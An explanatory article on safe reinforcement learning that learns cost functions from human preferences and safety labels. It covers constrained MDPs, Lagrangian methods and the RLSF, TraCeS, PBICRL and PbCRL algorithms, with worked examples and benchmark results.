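# Safe reinforcement learning from human preferences without an explicit safety reward

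## What is safe reinforcement learning, and why learn safety from preferences?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical score for the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid causing harm, both in use and, where possible, while it is still learning. Most work in the field starts from an engineer's formula for what counts as harm. When nobody can write a good formula, people can often still judge which of two examples of behaviour is better, and a growing line of research tries to infer the safety rules from these judgements.

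At each step, the environment is in some *state* $s$, such as the position and speed of a robot and of everything near it. The agent picks an *action* $a$ using its *policy* $\pi$, a rule that in general gives a probability for every action in every state. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a *reward* $r(s,a)$. A full sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*, a short piece of one is a *segment*, and one run from start to finish is an *episode*. Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ a little below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The *task reward* measures how well the agent does the task and does not account for safety.

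In *online* training, the agent tries out its current policy, in the world or in a simulator, and learns from the results. Outside a simulator this is risky because an agent that learns by trial and error will sometimes try harmful actions, as Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. *Offline* training uses only a fixed log of past behaviour. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) extended this approach to human feedback in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. A person compares segments replayed from the log, and the log and comparisons are used to train both the reward model and the policy without new trials. They also found that in many standard offline benchmarks, replacing every reward with zero or a constant produced a policy about as good as one trained on the true rewards, because the quality of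 the log mattered far more than the reward values. A good offline score is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward is correct.

### Budgets, prices and penalties

The standard way to state the safety demand is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. Alongside the reward there is a *cost* $c(s,a)$, a charge for each unsafe state or action. (A "safety reward" is the same number with its sign reversed.) The problem is then

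$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d,$$

where $d$ is the *budget*.

The constraint applies to an average over runs, so it is weaker than it may look. A policy that incurs a cost of 1 in every run has the same average cost as one that incurs 100 in one run out of a hundred and nothing in the rest, so both satisfy the same constraints. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object to the measure because it treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. Stricter constraints can apply to every single step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a limit on the torque in a robot's joints, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware.

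A common way to solve the constrained problem is the *Lagrangian method*, which turns the constraint into a price. It introduces a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ and works with

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

For any fixed $\lambda$ the term $\lambda d$ does not depend on the policy, so finding the best policy is ordinary reinforcement learning on the altered reward $r-\lambda c$. Training alternates between improving the policy on that reward and moving the price:

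$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big),$$

with $\eta$ a step size. The price goes up while the policy overspends its budget and comes down while there is slack. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) describes this kind of update as an idealised template. Real algorithms only have a sampled estimate of $J_C$, and they vary the details.

The older and simpler habit is *reward shaping*: subtract a fixed penalty $K$ from the task reward for every violation and train as usual. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, observe that a fixed penalty is just the Lagrangian method with a step size of zero, so that the price never leaves its starting value. (Some authors keep the term "shaping" for hints that speed up learning, ideally without changing which policy is best. A safety penalty is meant to change which policy is best, and the broad sense of the term includes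 it.)

### Two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can take a safe route, which earns a task reward of 4, or a shortcut, which earns 10 but involves one safety violation, such as driving through a space where people are working. On task reward alone, the shortcut is optimal. With a penalty of $K$ per violation, the shortcut is worth $10-K$, so it remains optimal if $K$ is below 6. The routes tie when $K$ is 6, and the safe route is optimal when $K$ is higher.

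The figure of 6 is the difference between two task rewards and is unrelated to how bad the violation is. If a later task gives a reward of 40 for its shortcut, a penalty of 7 that worked in the earlier task won't prevent the violation.

With a budget of zero, this arithmetic is unnecessary, because only the safe route has an expected cost of zero, whatever the reward for the shortcut. With a budget of 0.1, the best policy is randomised. It takes the shortcut in one run out of ten, for an expected reward of $0.9\times4+0.1\times10=4.6$. No fixed penalty makes this policy the unique optimum. Below 6, the robot always takes the shortcut and exceeds the budget; above 6, it never does and leaves the budget unused; at 6, every mixture of the two routes has the same expected reward after the penalty. Ramirez and colleagues prove a similar result for a small non-convex problem, where every penalty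 coefficient leads to a solution that either violates the constraint or satisfies it by more than required and performs worse as a result.

The multiplier handles this case, but the policy oscillates. Suppose $\eta=1$, $\lambda$ starts at 0, and the policy adapts fully after each update. The robot takes the shortcut, the cost is 1, and $\lambda$ rises by $1-0.1=0.9$. After seven such updates $\lambda$ is 6.3 and the robot switches to the safe route. The cost is now 0, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.1 per update until it drops below 6 and the robot returns to the shortcut. In the long run the robot takes the shortcut once for every nine rounds on the safe route, which gives the right average, but no single round's policy is optimal. At $\lambda=6$ the Lagrangian equals 4.6 whatever the robot does, the same value as the best reward within the budget. This is an instance of the zero duality gap, which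 *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) uses to support its statement that the method converges to the optimum given unlimited data. The oscillation is still a problem in practice, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller from control engineering to damp it.

Benchmark results support the complaint about fixed penalties. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and recorded the largest one that kept the final return above 75% of its unpenalised level. It was 1 in DarkRoom, 10 for the simulated runner HalfCheetah and 30 for the four-legged Ant, so a multiplier that works in one environment can be far too large for another. Ray and colleagues note that an agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may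 learn nothing if it is too severe. A designer also can't work out the right penalty from the safety requirement before training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the same team's benchmark suite release, illustrates this with a car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. Ordinary training fixes the fine at the start, while constrained training fixes the acceptable collision rate and adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

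Penalties can still be useful. Ramirez and colleagues, who argue for constraints, grant that a penalty suits a soft preference and that a constraint satisfied on the training data may fail on new data.

### The cost function nobody can write

With a budget, the designer no longer has to guess $K$, but somebody still has to write $c$, so constrained training is no better than shaping in this respect. Ray and colleagues report the criticism that constrained reinforcement learning is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it" (alignment being the problem of getting an agent to do what its user intends).

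Experts can be very bad at designing reward functions, as work on autonomous driving shows. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used nine published reward functions to score two drives: one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. They then calculated how often a car could crash and still score higher than if it stayed parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, it could crash about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a legally drunk American driver of 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game and shouldn't be held to road standards. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted weights or terms by trial and error until the learned policy looked satisfactory.

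Omissions do more damage than bad weights because training cannot correct for them. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a penalty for collisions alone scores a string of near misses the same as careful driving. In the two-route example, if the cost function counts only contact and the shortcut takes the robot within a hand's breadth of a worker, the recorded cost is 0. The policy is within any budget, the multiplier stays at zero, and the robot takes the shortcut every time, while the engineer sees a cost curve that suggests perfect safety. Setting a cost too low can have the same effect. If a violation has a cost of 0.05 when it should be 1, a budget of 0.1 allows it on every run. Conversely, if the cost function also penalizes the safe route, a robot with a zero budget has no way to do its job.

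Automating reward design has not removed the difficulty. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes and revises the reward code. One resulting policy, for a robot that scratches a patient's itch, earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Human judgement may not fix this, because a comparison can teach a safety rule only if the person making it can see the danger. In the same study, two raters watched video of the policies. Their ratings of task completion correlated with benchmark scores at 0.78 on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm manipulation tasks, but only at 0.36 on the assistive tasks. Two raters are very few, but the likely reason for the lower correlation is that force is hard to see on video.

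When people can see whether behavior is safe, their comparisons are a useful way to learn safety. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that many real constraints are hard to express as a formula because they are subjective or depend on a whole trajectory, and that expert demonstrations, the other usual source, are expensive and sometimes impossible to collect. Ray and colleagues conjecture that a learned cost for striking a human should apply to any job, while a learned reward for assembling one product may be worthless for the next.

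### From comparisons to scores

Turning comparisons into numbers takes a model of how people choose. Nearly all the work in this area uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical model from 1952. Let $\hat r$ be a learned reward function, typically a neural network, and let $\hat R(\sigma)=\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)$ be its sum over a segment $\sigma$. The model sets the chance that a person prefers $\sigma^1$ to $\sigma^2$ at

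$$\hat P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}+e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2))}}.$$

Training adjusts $\hat r$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss over the collected answers,

$$-\sum \Big[\mu_1\log \hat P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)+\mu_2\log \hat P(\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1)\Big],$$

where $\mu_1=1,\ \mu_2=0$ if the person chose the first segment, and the reverse if the second.

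Suppose a person watches the robot on both routes and picks the safe one. A reward model that has learned only the task scores the safe route 4 and the shortcut 10. It gives the person's choice a probability of $1/(1+e^{6})\approx 0.0025$, and the loss is about 6.0. If the model learns to subtract 8 points for the violation, the shortcut's score falls to 2, the probability of the person's choice rises to $1/(1+e^{-2})\approx 0.88$, and the loss drops to 0.13. Training to reduce the loss can therefore teach the model a safety penalty that nobody wrote down.

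In the same calculation, the loss would have fallen just as far if the model had added 8 points to the safe route and learned nothing about violations. Only further comparisons, with violations in other settings, can separate the two explanations. Adding a constant to both totals also leaves every probability unchanged, so the comparisons determine the difference between totals but not their zero point. This doesn't affect ranking, but it complicates setting a budget, which needs an absolute level. The comparison also records only which route a person prefers, so someone who dislikes the danger and someone who wants the parcel to go past a particular door on the safe route would give the same answer.

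The modern form of the method comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), who scaled earlier preference-learning systems up to neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. In their system, an agent trained on the current reward estimate while people compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long and the reward model was refitted to the answers so far. Contractors took three to five seconds for an average comparison. Because people sometimes make mistakes even on easy pairs, the researchers assumed that 10% of answers were random. They used 700 human comparisons for each of eight simulated robotics tasks, and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took 900 bits of feedback. They also did runs in which a program, instead of a person, answered every query by looking up which clip had the higher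 true reward. This substitute for human answers is still common. For example, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, generate the preference labels for their main robotics experiments by formula from known rewards.

The 2017 system had no written reward and learned the whole goal from people. Safe reinforcement learning from preferences is usually easier because the task reward is given and only the safety part has to be learned. Ray and colleagues had already noted that techniques for learning rewards from human data would also work for learning costs.

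### What a method may know

Papers in this area often claim to need "no explicit safety reward", but strictly this excludes only per-step costs, so the phrase covers very different situations. A method without those costs can still receive *safety-only preferences*, in which people judge only which behaviour is safer, or *binary safety labels*, a yes or no for each segment or trajectory. In either case, someone has already separated safety from the goal by asking about it on its own. Li and colleagues use both, and treat the yes-or-no label as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory exactly at the budget, which also fixes the otherwise undetermined zero point.

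With *mixed preferences*, each answer reflects both the person's goals and their safety concerns, and no label records which of them decided it. Lin and Brown make the same distinction. They class Safe RLHF, which collects a distinct type of label for each objective, as a method that needs task and safety separated in advance, and they work with mixed preferences from a crowd. Only the last two rows of the table lack a separate safety signal.

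| What the method receives | In the two-route example | Separate safety signal? | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step costs | The step with the violation costs 1 | Yes, as an explicit number | The *Safety Gym* benchmark from OpenAI |
| Safety-only preferences | "The first route is safer" | Yes | Li and colleagues; a comparison method in Lin and Brown |
| Binary safety labels | "First route safe, shortcut unsafe" | Yes | Li and colleagues |
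| Mixed preferences from one person | "I prefer the first route", with no reason recorded | No | Christiano and colleagues; Shin and colleagues |
| Mixed preferences from a crowd | Many such answers from people with different destinations in mind, and no record of who wanted what | No | The main method of Lin and Brown |

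## How is a cost function learned from safety judgements?

The standard method replaces the hand-written cost $c(s,a)$ with a neural network $\hat c(s,a)$ and keeps the rest of constrained training the same. People, or a program used in their place, compare trajectories on safety or label them safe or unsafe. Engineers fit the network to these judgements, and a constrained algorithm then trains the policy using both the task reward and the learned cost.

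### The two losses

For comparisons, the fit uses the Bradley-Terry model with the sign turned round, because the trajectory with the lower total should win. Let $\hat C(\tau)=\sum_t\gamma^t\hat c(s_t,a_t)$ be the learned cost of a trajectory $\tau$, and let $g(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ be the logistic function. Then

$$\hat P(\tau^1\succ\tau^2)=g\big(\hat C(\tau^2)-\hat C(\tau^1)\big),$$

and the pairwise loss is the same cross-entropy as for a learned reward. It still leaves the zero point open, so the recipe adds a second loss for binary safety labels. Li and colleagues give their imaginary trajectory at the budget a learned cost of 0. Calling a trajectory safe then amounts to preferring it to the imaginary one, which has probability $g(0-\hat C(\tau))=g(-\hat C(\tau))$. With $y=1$ for "safe" and $y=0$ for "unsafe", the label loss is

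$$\mathcal L_{\text{label}}=-\sum\Big[y\log g(-\hat C(\tau))+(1-y)\log g(\hat C(\tau))\Big].$$

Suppose the delivery robot's safe route has a learned cost of −1 and its shortcut a learned cost of 3. The model gives the safe route a probability of $g(4)\approx0.98$ of being judged safer than the shortcut and a probability of $g(1)\approx0.73$ of being labelled "safe". If we add 5 to both costs, the comparison probability stays at 0.98, but the label probability falls to $g(-4)\approx0.02$. The loss on the safe route's "safe" label rises from 0.31 to 4.02, so training brings the costs back down.

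The policy then has to satisfy $J_{\hat C}(\pi)\le0$, because the learned function already accounts for the budget. For example, if the true budget is 20, episodes last 1,000 steps and there is no discounting, one function that fits every label perfectly is $c(s,a)-0.02$. It assigns $-0.02$ to each harmless step and $0.98$ to a collision, so the algorithm doesn't need to be given the figure 20. Li and colleagues train the policy with PPO-Lagrangian, which combines the multiplier method with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm that limits how far one update can move the policy).

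A safety judgement on a whole trajectory doesn't show where the violation happened or how severe it was. Most research on learned costs addresses one of these two gaps.

### Finding the unsafe step

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) proposed RLSF (reinforcement learning from safety feedback), which learns a cost function from labels on trajectory segments. An evaluator watches a trajectory, then labels its consecutive segments, and must label a segment unsafe if any state in it was unsafe. Each state-action pair has a cost of 0 or 1, and the designer has to supply the cost budget.

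If $p(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that a state-action pair is safe, the probability that a segment is safe is the product $\prod_t p(s_t,a_t)$. Fitting this product directly makes the gradients unstable on long segments, where the product can be tiny. Even with $p=0.99$ at every step, it is about 0.00004 over 1,000 steps. RLSF therefore changes the term for unsafe segments from $1-\prod_t p(s_t,a_t)$, the probability that at least one step was unsafe, to $\prod_t\big(1-p(s_t,a_t)\big)$, the probability that every step was unsafe.

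That is plainly false of most unsafe segments. But the change splits the loss into a separate term for each step, so every step inherits its segment's label and the problem becomes ordinary classification with noisy labels. The noise affects only safe steps. An unsafe step can only appear in an unsafe segment, while a safe step may appear in either kind. Let $n_{\text{safe}}$ and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ count a pair's appearances in segments with each label. The best possible classifier gives

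$$p^*(s,a)=\frac{n_{\text{safe}}(s,a)}{n_{\text{safe}}(s,a)+n_{\text{unsafe}}(s,a)},$$

and RLSF charges a cost of 1 wherever $p^*$ is below one half.

Suppose the delivery robot crosses a lobby at the start of every trip, and early in training seven trips out of ten go on to the shortcut. If the evaluator labels whole trips, the lobby gets $p^*=0.3$ and RLSF assigns a cost to crossing it, though nothing bad ever happens there. With a budget of zero, the robot can no longer leave. Such errors can only add cost. Chirra and colleagues therefore prove that a policy within budget on the learned cost is also within budget on the true one, provided the labels cover every state and the classifier is optimal. Labelling shorter segments reduces the error, but only single-step segments are guaranteed to remove it.

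Chirra and colleagues used one label per episode for the simpler tasks, such as running under a speed limit. They used one label per step for the harder ones, including Goal, where a simulated robot must reach a series of targets without touching hazards, and Push, where it must also move a box. Contact with an obstacle in these tasks is so brief that a label for a longer segment would not pinpoint it. A driving simulator also needed single-step labels, because an untrained driver was so dangerous that every long segment would have been unsafe. A script with access to the true cost generated all the labels. Few people would label a drive step by step, and the researchers list this reliance on state-level feedback as a limitation.

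With those labels, RLSF reached roughly 80% of the return of the oracle's best run on 7 of 11 benchmark tasks. On the Goal task with a simple point-shaped robot and a cost budget of 40, RLSF had a return of 24.7 and a cost of 35.1, while the oracle's best run had a return of 26.2 and a cost of 34.2. With a car-shaped robot, both slightly exceeded the budget, with costs of 41.3 for RLSF and 41.7 for the oracle.

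RLSF also reduces the number of trajectories that the evaluator has to see. A hash function sorts states into coarse bins, and the evaluator sees a trajectory only if enough of its states fall into bins that no labelled trajectory has visited. As the policy stabilises, it reaches fewer new states, so the number of queries falls without a preset schedule. This rule used about 1,950 queries and gave better results than selecting trajectories at random or by the classifier's uncertainty, each with 2,000 queries.

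Ray and colleagues conjectured that learned costs should be reusable, and a further experiment by Chirra and colleagues partly tests this. They learned a cost function with the point robot, left out the inputs that described the robot's own body, and used the frozen function to train a four-legged robot from scratch. On Goal, the four-legged robot had a return of 1.20 at a cost of 37.3, compared with 1.45 and 40.9 when it trained on the true cost. The cost function still worked with a different body, but the task was the same, so the experiment doesn't test transfer to a new task.

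*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) removes the need for a known budget. It receives only an "accept" or "reject" label for a whole trajectory, or for its opening part up to a checkpoint, and assumes that later good behaviour cannot undo a violation. It also models the probability of acceptance as a product of per-step factors, $\prod_t p_t$, with each factor between 0 and 1. Unlike in RLSF, $p_t$ depends on a running summary of the trajectory so far. The same bump can therefore reduce the probability of acceptance only slightly early in an episode, but greatly once the robot has used up most of its tolerance. Low and colleagues fit the product itself by summing the factors' logarithms, each floored at −7 for numerical stability.

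Suppose the factors $p_t$ for four steps are 0.99, 0.98, 0.30 and 0.99. Their product is 0.29, so the model predicts a rejection, and nearly all of the drop comes at the third step. TraCeS uses $-\log p_t$ as the cost of each step, which gives 0.01, 0.02, 1.20 and 0.01. Ordinary constrained training can use these costs directly.

The constraint itself is different from the usual one. It requires a share $q$ of trajectories to be acceptable, and Low and colleagues replace it with a condition on the average summed cost:

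$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t-\log p_t\Big]\le-\log q.$$

By Jensen's inequality, any policy that satisfies this condition also has an average predicted acceptance probability of at least $q$, but the converse does not hold. For example, when $q=0.9$, the learned budget is about 0.105. A policy whose trajectories have an acceptance probability of 1 in 95% of cases and 0.01 in the rest averages about 0.95, which exceeds $q$, but its average cost is $0.05\times4.6=0.23$, more than twice the learned budget. If the estimator is accurate, the replacement constraint is therefore conservative.

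Low and colleagues' main comparison covers eight tasks, with labels built from a hidden cost limit of 25. TraCeS had an average cost below 25 on all eight, and RLSF, which was given the limit, on seven. TraCeS had higher returns than RLSF on six tasks and needed fewer labelled trajectories on six, though it still needed between about 2,700 and 5,800. RLSF was clearly better on the two-legged Walker2d, with a return of 2,798 at a cost of 0.3, against 2,211 at 24.1 for TraCeS. The learned costs tend to peak near the step where the hidden running total crosses the limit and acceptance turns into rejection. Earlier violations contributed just as much to the total, and Low and colleagues say that the learned costs should not be read as a recovery of the true costs. In a small test with human labels, a person marked whether a simulated runner fell within 150 steps. With 100 labelled trajectories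 per run, TraCeS avoided violations more often than RLSF.

### Measuring how bad it was

Suppose a policy's next ten episodes include nine with a true cost of 5 and one with a true cost of 200. The mean is 24.5, which is over a budget of 20. A learned model that predicts 5 for each of the nine and 60 for the tenth has perfect accuracy on comparisons and labels, because it ranks the episodes correctly and puts each on the right side of the budget. But its predicted mean is only 10.5, so the policy appears to be well under budget and constrained training lets it take more risks.

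The logistic function makes this kind of error likely. Once an unsafe trajectory has a learned cost of 5, the gradient of its label loss is under 0.007, so training barely raises the cost further, however terrible the trajectory was. Comparisons with safer trajectories saturate in the same way. Li and colleagues argue that true safety costs are typically heavy-tailed, with a few episodes far worse than the rest, because one accident leads to others. For example, a robot that has hit an obstacle is often still among obstacles. The plain Bradley-Terry model tends to produce a more symmetric distribution and therefore underestimates the mean cost, whereas RLSF overestimates cost.

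TraCeS doesn't collect judgements of severity either. With a budget of 20, an episode costing 21 gets the same "reject" as one costing 200. With $q=0.9$, the policy in the example meets the required acceptance rate, since nine episodes in ten are acceptable. But TraCeS enforces a stricter condition, which would rule the policy out if the model were confident that the tenth episode was unacceptable. For example, if the model assigned that episode an acceptance probability of 0.01 and the others 1, the average cost would be $0.1\times4.6=0.46$, well over the learned budget of 0.105.

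People can also say how much worse one violation is than another. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, ask for this directly. The person sorts demonstrations into ranked groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and gives a rough idea of the gaps between them. The method, PBICRL, assumes a reward of the form

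$$r(s)=\sum_k\big(w_k+b_k v_k\big)\,\phi_k(s),$$

where the features $\phi_k$ describe the state (for example, whether the robot is inside a certain region) and the known weights $w_k$ make up the task reward. The method has to find the penalties $v_k$ and the switches $b_k$, which are 1 if a feature is a constraint and 0 if it isn't. The rankings are mixed preferences, because they depend on the task as well as on safety, but with the task part known, the fit only has to explain what is left over.

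Every demonstration in a better group counts as preferred to every demonstration in a worse one. Three groups of 60 thus yield 10,800 pairs, and nobody has to answer a single pairwise question. For a demonstration $i$ from group $k$ and a demonstration $j$ from a worse group $l$, the model sets the probability of the observed preference at

$$g\big(\bar R_i-\bar R_j-m_{kl}\big),$$

where $\bar R$ is a scaled average reward per step and $m_{kl}$ is a margin. The better demonstration must lead by $m_{kl}$ before the model gives even odds, so a large margin between "bad" and "very bad" leads to a large penalty for whatever separates them.

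PBICRL searches for the unknowns with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method of random sampling. At each iteration, it picks one feature and either flips its switch or changes its penalty by a random amount. It keeps the change if the rankings become more probable, and otherwise keeps it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old. Unlike most earlier methods for inferring constraints, PBICRL doesn't have to train a new policy at each iteration.

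In a navigation task with two forbidden regions, whose true penalties were 10 and 100, PBICRL without margins identified both regions as constraints but underestimated the severe penalty. Papadimitriou and Brown then specified that the gap between bad and very bad was about four times the gap between good and bad, and tuned the margins until the fitted rewards matched that ratio. This improved the estimate a lot, but the ratio came from the true rewards, and a real person might judge it less accurately.

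In two other tasks, simulated runners faced a penalty beyond an unknown position. The mean squared error of the inferred position was 0.07 for HalfCheetah and 0.20 for Ant, against 70 and 103 for a method that learns from demonstrations alone. PBICRL took just under an hour on each task, and the other method took about six hours. The comparison is not quite fair, since PBICRL had 100 demonstrations marked as bad, while the other method had only demonstrations presented as good, some of which broke the constraint. A more serious limitation is that someone must write down the features, or at least their general form, which for an autonomous car could be most of the work of writing the cost function.

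### The dead zone

Li and colleagues try to correct the underestimate without asking people any extra questions. Their method, PbCRL (preference-based constrained reinforcement learning), changes the label loss for unsafe trajectories from $-\log g(\hat C(\tau))$ to

$$-\log g\big(\hat C(\tau)-\delta\big),\qquad\delta>0.$$

The interval from 0 to $\delta$ is the *dead zone*. It works like a margin in PBICRL, placed between every unsafe trajectory and an imaginary trajectory whose cost equals the budget. For an unsafe trajectory with a learned cost of 3, raising $\delta$ from 0 to 1 increases the loss from 0.049 to 0.127 and the gradient that raises the trajectory's cost from 0.047 to 0.119.

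Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone gives a heavier right tail than the plain label loss, so learned costs above any given positive level are more probable. In the proof, the learned cost of each unsafe trajectory is a free parameter that gradient descent adjusts using only the label loss. From the same starting point, the cost learned with the dead zone is higher after every update. The proof compares two learned distributions and does not establish that either matches the true one.

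The same update rule also limits the effect. Subtracting $\delta$ from the dead-zone cost gives a value that follows the plain rule from a lower starting point, so it always stays below the plain cost. In the setting of the proof, the dead zone therefore raises the learned cost of each unsafe trajectory by less than $\delta$, whether its true cost was 21 or 200. A small increase can still change whether a policy passes. If nine safe episodes have learned costs of −0.5 and an unsafe one has 4, the mean is −0.05 and the policy passes. Raising the unsafe episode's cost to just under 5 brings the mean to just under 0.05, so the policy fails. If that cost had started at 2, the policy would have passed with or without the dead zone. In the full method, the network shares its weights across trajectories and also learns from comparisons, so the effect may be larger than the proof allows.

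PbCRL adds a further term to the loss,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SNR}}=-\zeta\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat C(\tau))}{H},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the preference labels in a batch and $\zeta$ sets the weight. Li and colleagues call the fraction a signal-to-noise ratio. Since $H$ depends only on the labels, the term simply rewards the network for spreading out its costs. The gradient of a policy's expected learned cost is a covariance between the cost of a trajectory and the direction that makes the trajectory more probable. If all trajectories have nearly the same cost, this covariance is close to zero and the policy has little to learn from. A larger variance raises the upper limit on the gradient, though it doesn't guarantee a larger gradient.

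On Goal, the term mainly improved the task reward. With $\zeta=0.001$, the final return was 23.4, compared with 20.7 without the term, while the final costs were almost identical at 18.5 and 18.4. Safety improved sooner with the term, with a cost of 18.4 halfway through training compared with 24.8 without it. At $\zeta=0.01$, the return fell to 6.5 and the final cost was over budget.

The cost network is trained in two stages. It first learns from 18,000 offline queries with $\delta$ fixed. During policy training, it is refined with another 2,000 queries on the current policy's trajectories, because the policy soon reaches situations that the offline data did not cover. With the offline stage alone, the costs were 22.7 on Goal and 37.5 on Push, both over budget. The second stage reduced them to 18.5 and 34.9.

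The online stage also adjusts $\delta$ by comparing the share of trajectories the model predicts to be unsafe with the share the evaluator labels unsafe. If the model predicts too few violations, $\delta$ should grow, and if it predicts too many, $\delta$ should shrink. But this check only counts violations. In the ten-episode example, both shares are one in ten, so $\delta$ stays the same even though the learned mean is 14 too low.

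A proof also shows that, under standard assumptions about step sizes and smoothness, PbCRL converges to a local optimum of the problem with the learned constraint. That constraint may differ from the true one.

### PbCRL in simulation

Li and colleagues evaluated PbCRL on simulated control, apart from a small language-model test. Six tasks came from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to the Safety Gym benchmark. Three of these, Goal, Push and Button, assign a cost of 1 for each collision. In Button, the robot must press the right button among moving obstacles. The other three tasks assign a cost of 1 for each time step in which the robot exceeds a speed limit. The plain Bradley-Terry method learns its cost function as Safe RLHF does, a method developed for language models. The oracle is PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost. Each table cell gives the true cost and then the return, averaged over five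 runs.

| Task (budget) | PbCRL | RLSF | Plain Bradley-Terry | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 18.5; 23.4 | 8.2; 5.8 | 27.0; 24.3 | 20.7; 23.5 |
| Push (35) | 34.9; 3.2 | 20.1; 1.1 | 41.9; 4.1 | 36.2; 4.8 |
| Button (40) | 37.5; 8.7 | 4.3; −2.0 | 50.8; 9.0 | 38.3; 9.0 |
| HalfCheetah (5) | 4.7; 2,367 | 3.3; 2,084 | 5.6; 2,494 | 4.8; 2,619 |
| Walker2d (5) | 4.6; 2,659 | 3.7; 2,415 | 4.9; 2,807 | 4.9; 3,057 |
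| Humanoid (5) | 4.9; 5,247 | 4.1; 4,816 | 5.9; 5,948 | 5.0; 5,876 |

PbCRL stayed within budget on all six tasks, which the oracle did not quite do. Its return was slightly below the oracle's on Goal and Button, and a third below on Push. Its advantage over the plain model was clearest on the first three tasks, where the plain model exceeded the budget by 20% to 35%. On the speed-limit tasks, the differences in cost were less than one standard deviation, and on Walker2d the plain model also stayed within budget and had a higher return than PbCRL.

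The results on Goal and Button fit the explanation about underestimated means fairly well. On Goal, the plain model's policy had an average learned cost of 0.12, very close to the learned budget of 0, but its true cost was 27. On Button, the plain model classified trajectories slightly more accurately than PbCRL did (82% against 80%), but its policy still exceeded the budget by more than 10. Li and colleagues also compared the learned and true cost distributions using the 2-Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. On Goal, this distance was 16.8 for PbCRL, 42.7 for the plain model and 68.1 for RLSF.

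Li and colleagues attribute RLSF's poor results to the overestimation that Chirra and colleagues had described for feedback on long segments. Chirra and colleagues had avoided that problem on Goal and Push by labelling single steps. With those labels, RLSF came close to the oracle on Goal, though with a budget twice as large. The table therefore shows that RLSF performs poorly with coarse feedback on these tasks, but not how the two methods compare when each gets the labels that suit it.

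The size of the dead zone makes a big difference. The next table gives the true cost, the return and the distance from the true distribution for four values of $\delta$.

| $\delta$ | Goal (budget 20) | Push (budget 35) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.1; 24.6; 38.9 | 42.5; 4.2; 36.1 |
| 0.1 | 27.5; 24.8; 33.5 | 40.3; 3.8; 35.8 |
| 1 | 18.5; 23.4; 16.8 | 34.9; 3.2; 20.3 |
| 2 | 16.5; 22.5; 29.1 | 30.9; 3.0; 23.6 |

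As $\delta$ grows, the true cost falls steadily, and the return generally falls too. Much like a fixed penalty, $\delta$ leaves the policy unsafe if it is too small and wastes return if it is too large. The best value was 1 on both tasks, which is encouraging, but compiling this table required the true cost function. A simpler remedy would be to train the plain model with a stricter budget. Li and colleagues tried this on Goal and found that it reduced the true cost, but with a worse trade-off against return than PbCRL's. They add that a user who has only preference labels doesn't know the true budget and so can't tell how far to tighten it.

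With a budget of 20 on every task, PbCRL went slightly over on HalfCheetah (20.3) and Push (20.7). Returns on Push and Button fell sharply for every method, including the oracle, so the main results depend partly on budgets that suit each task.

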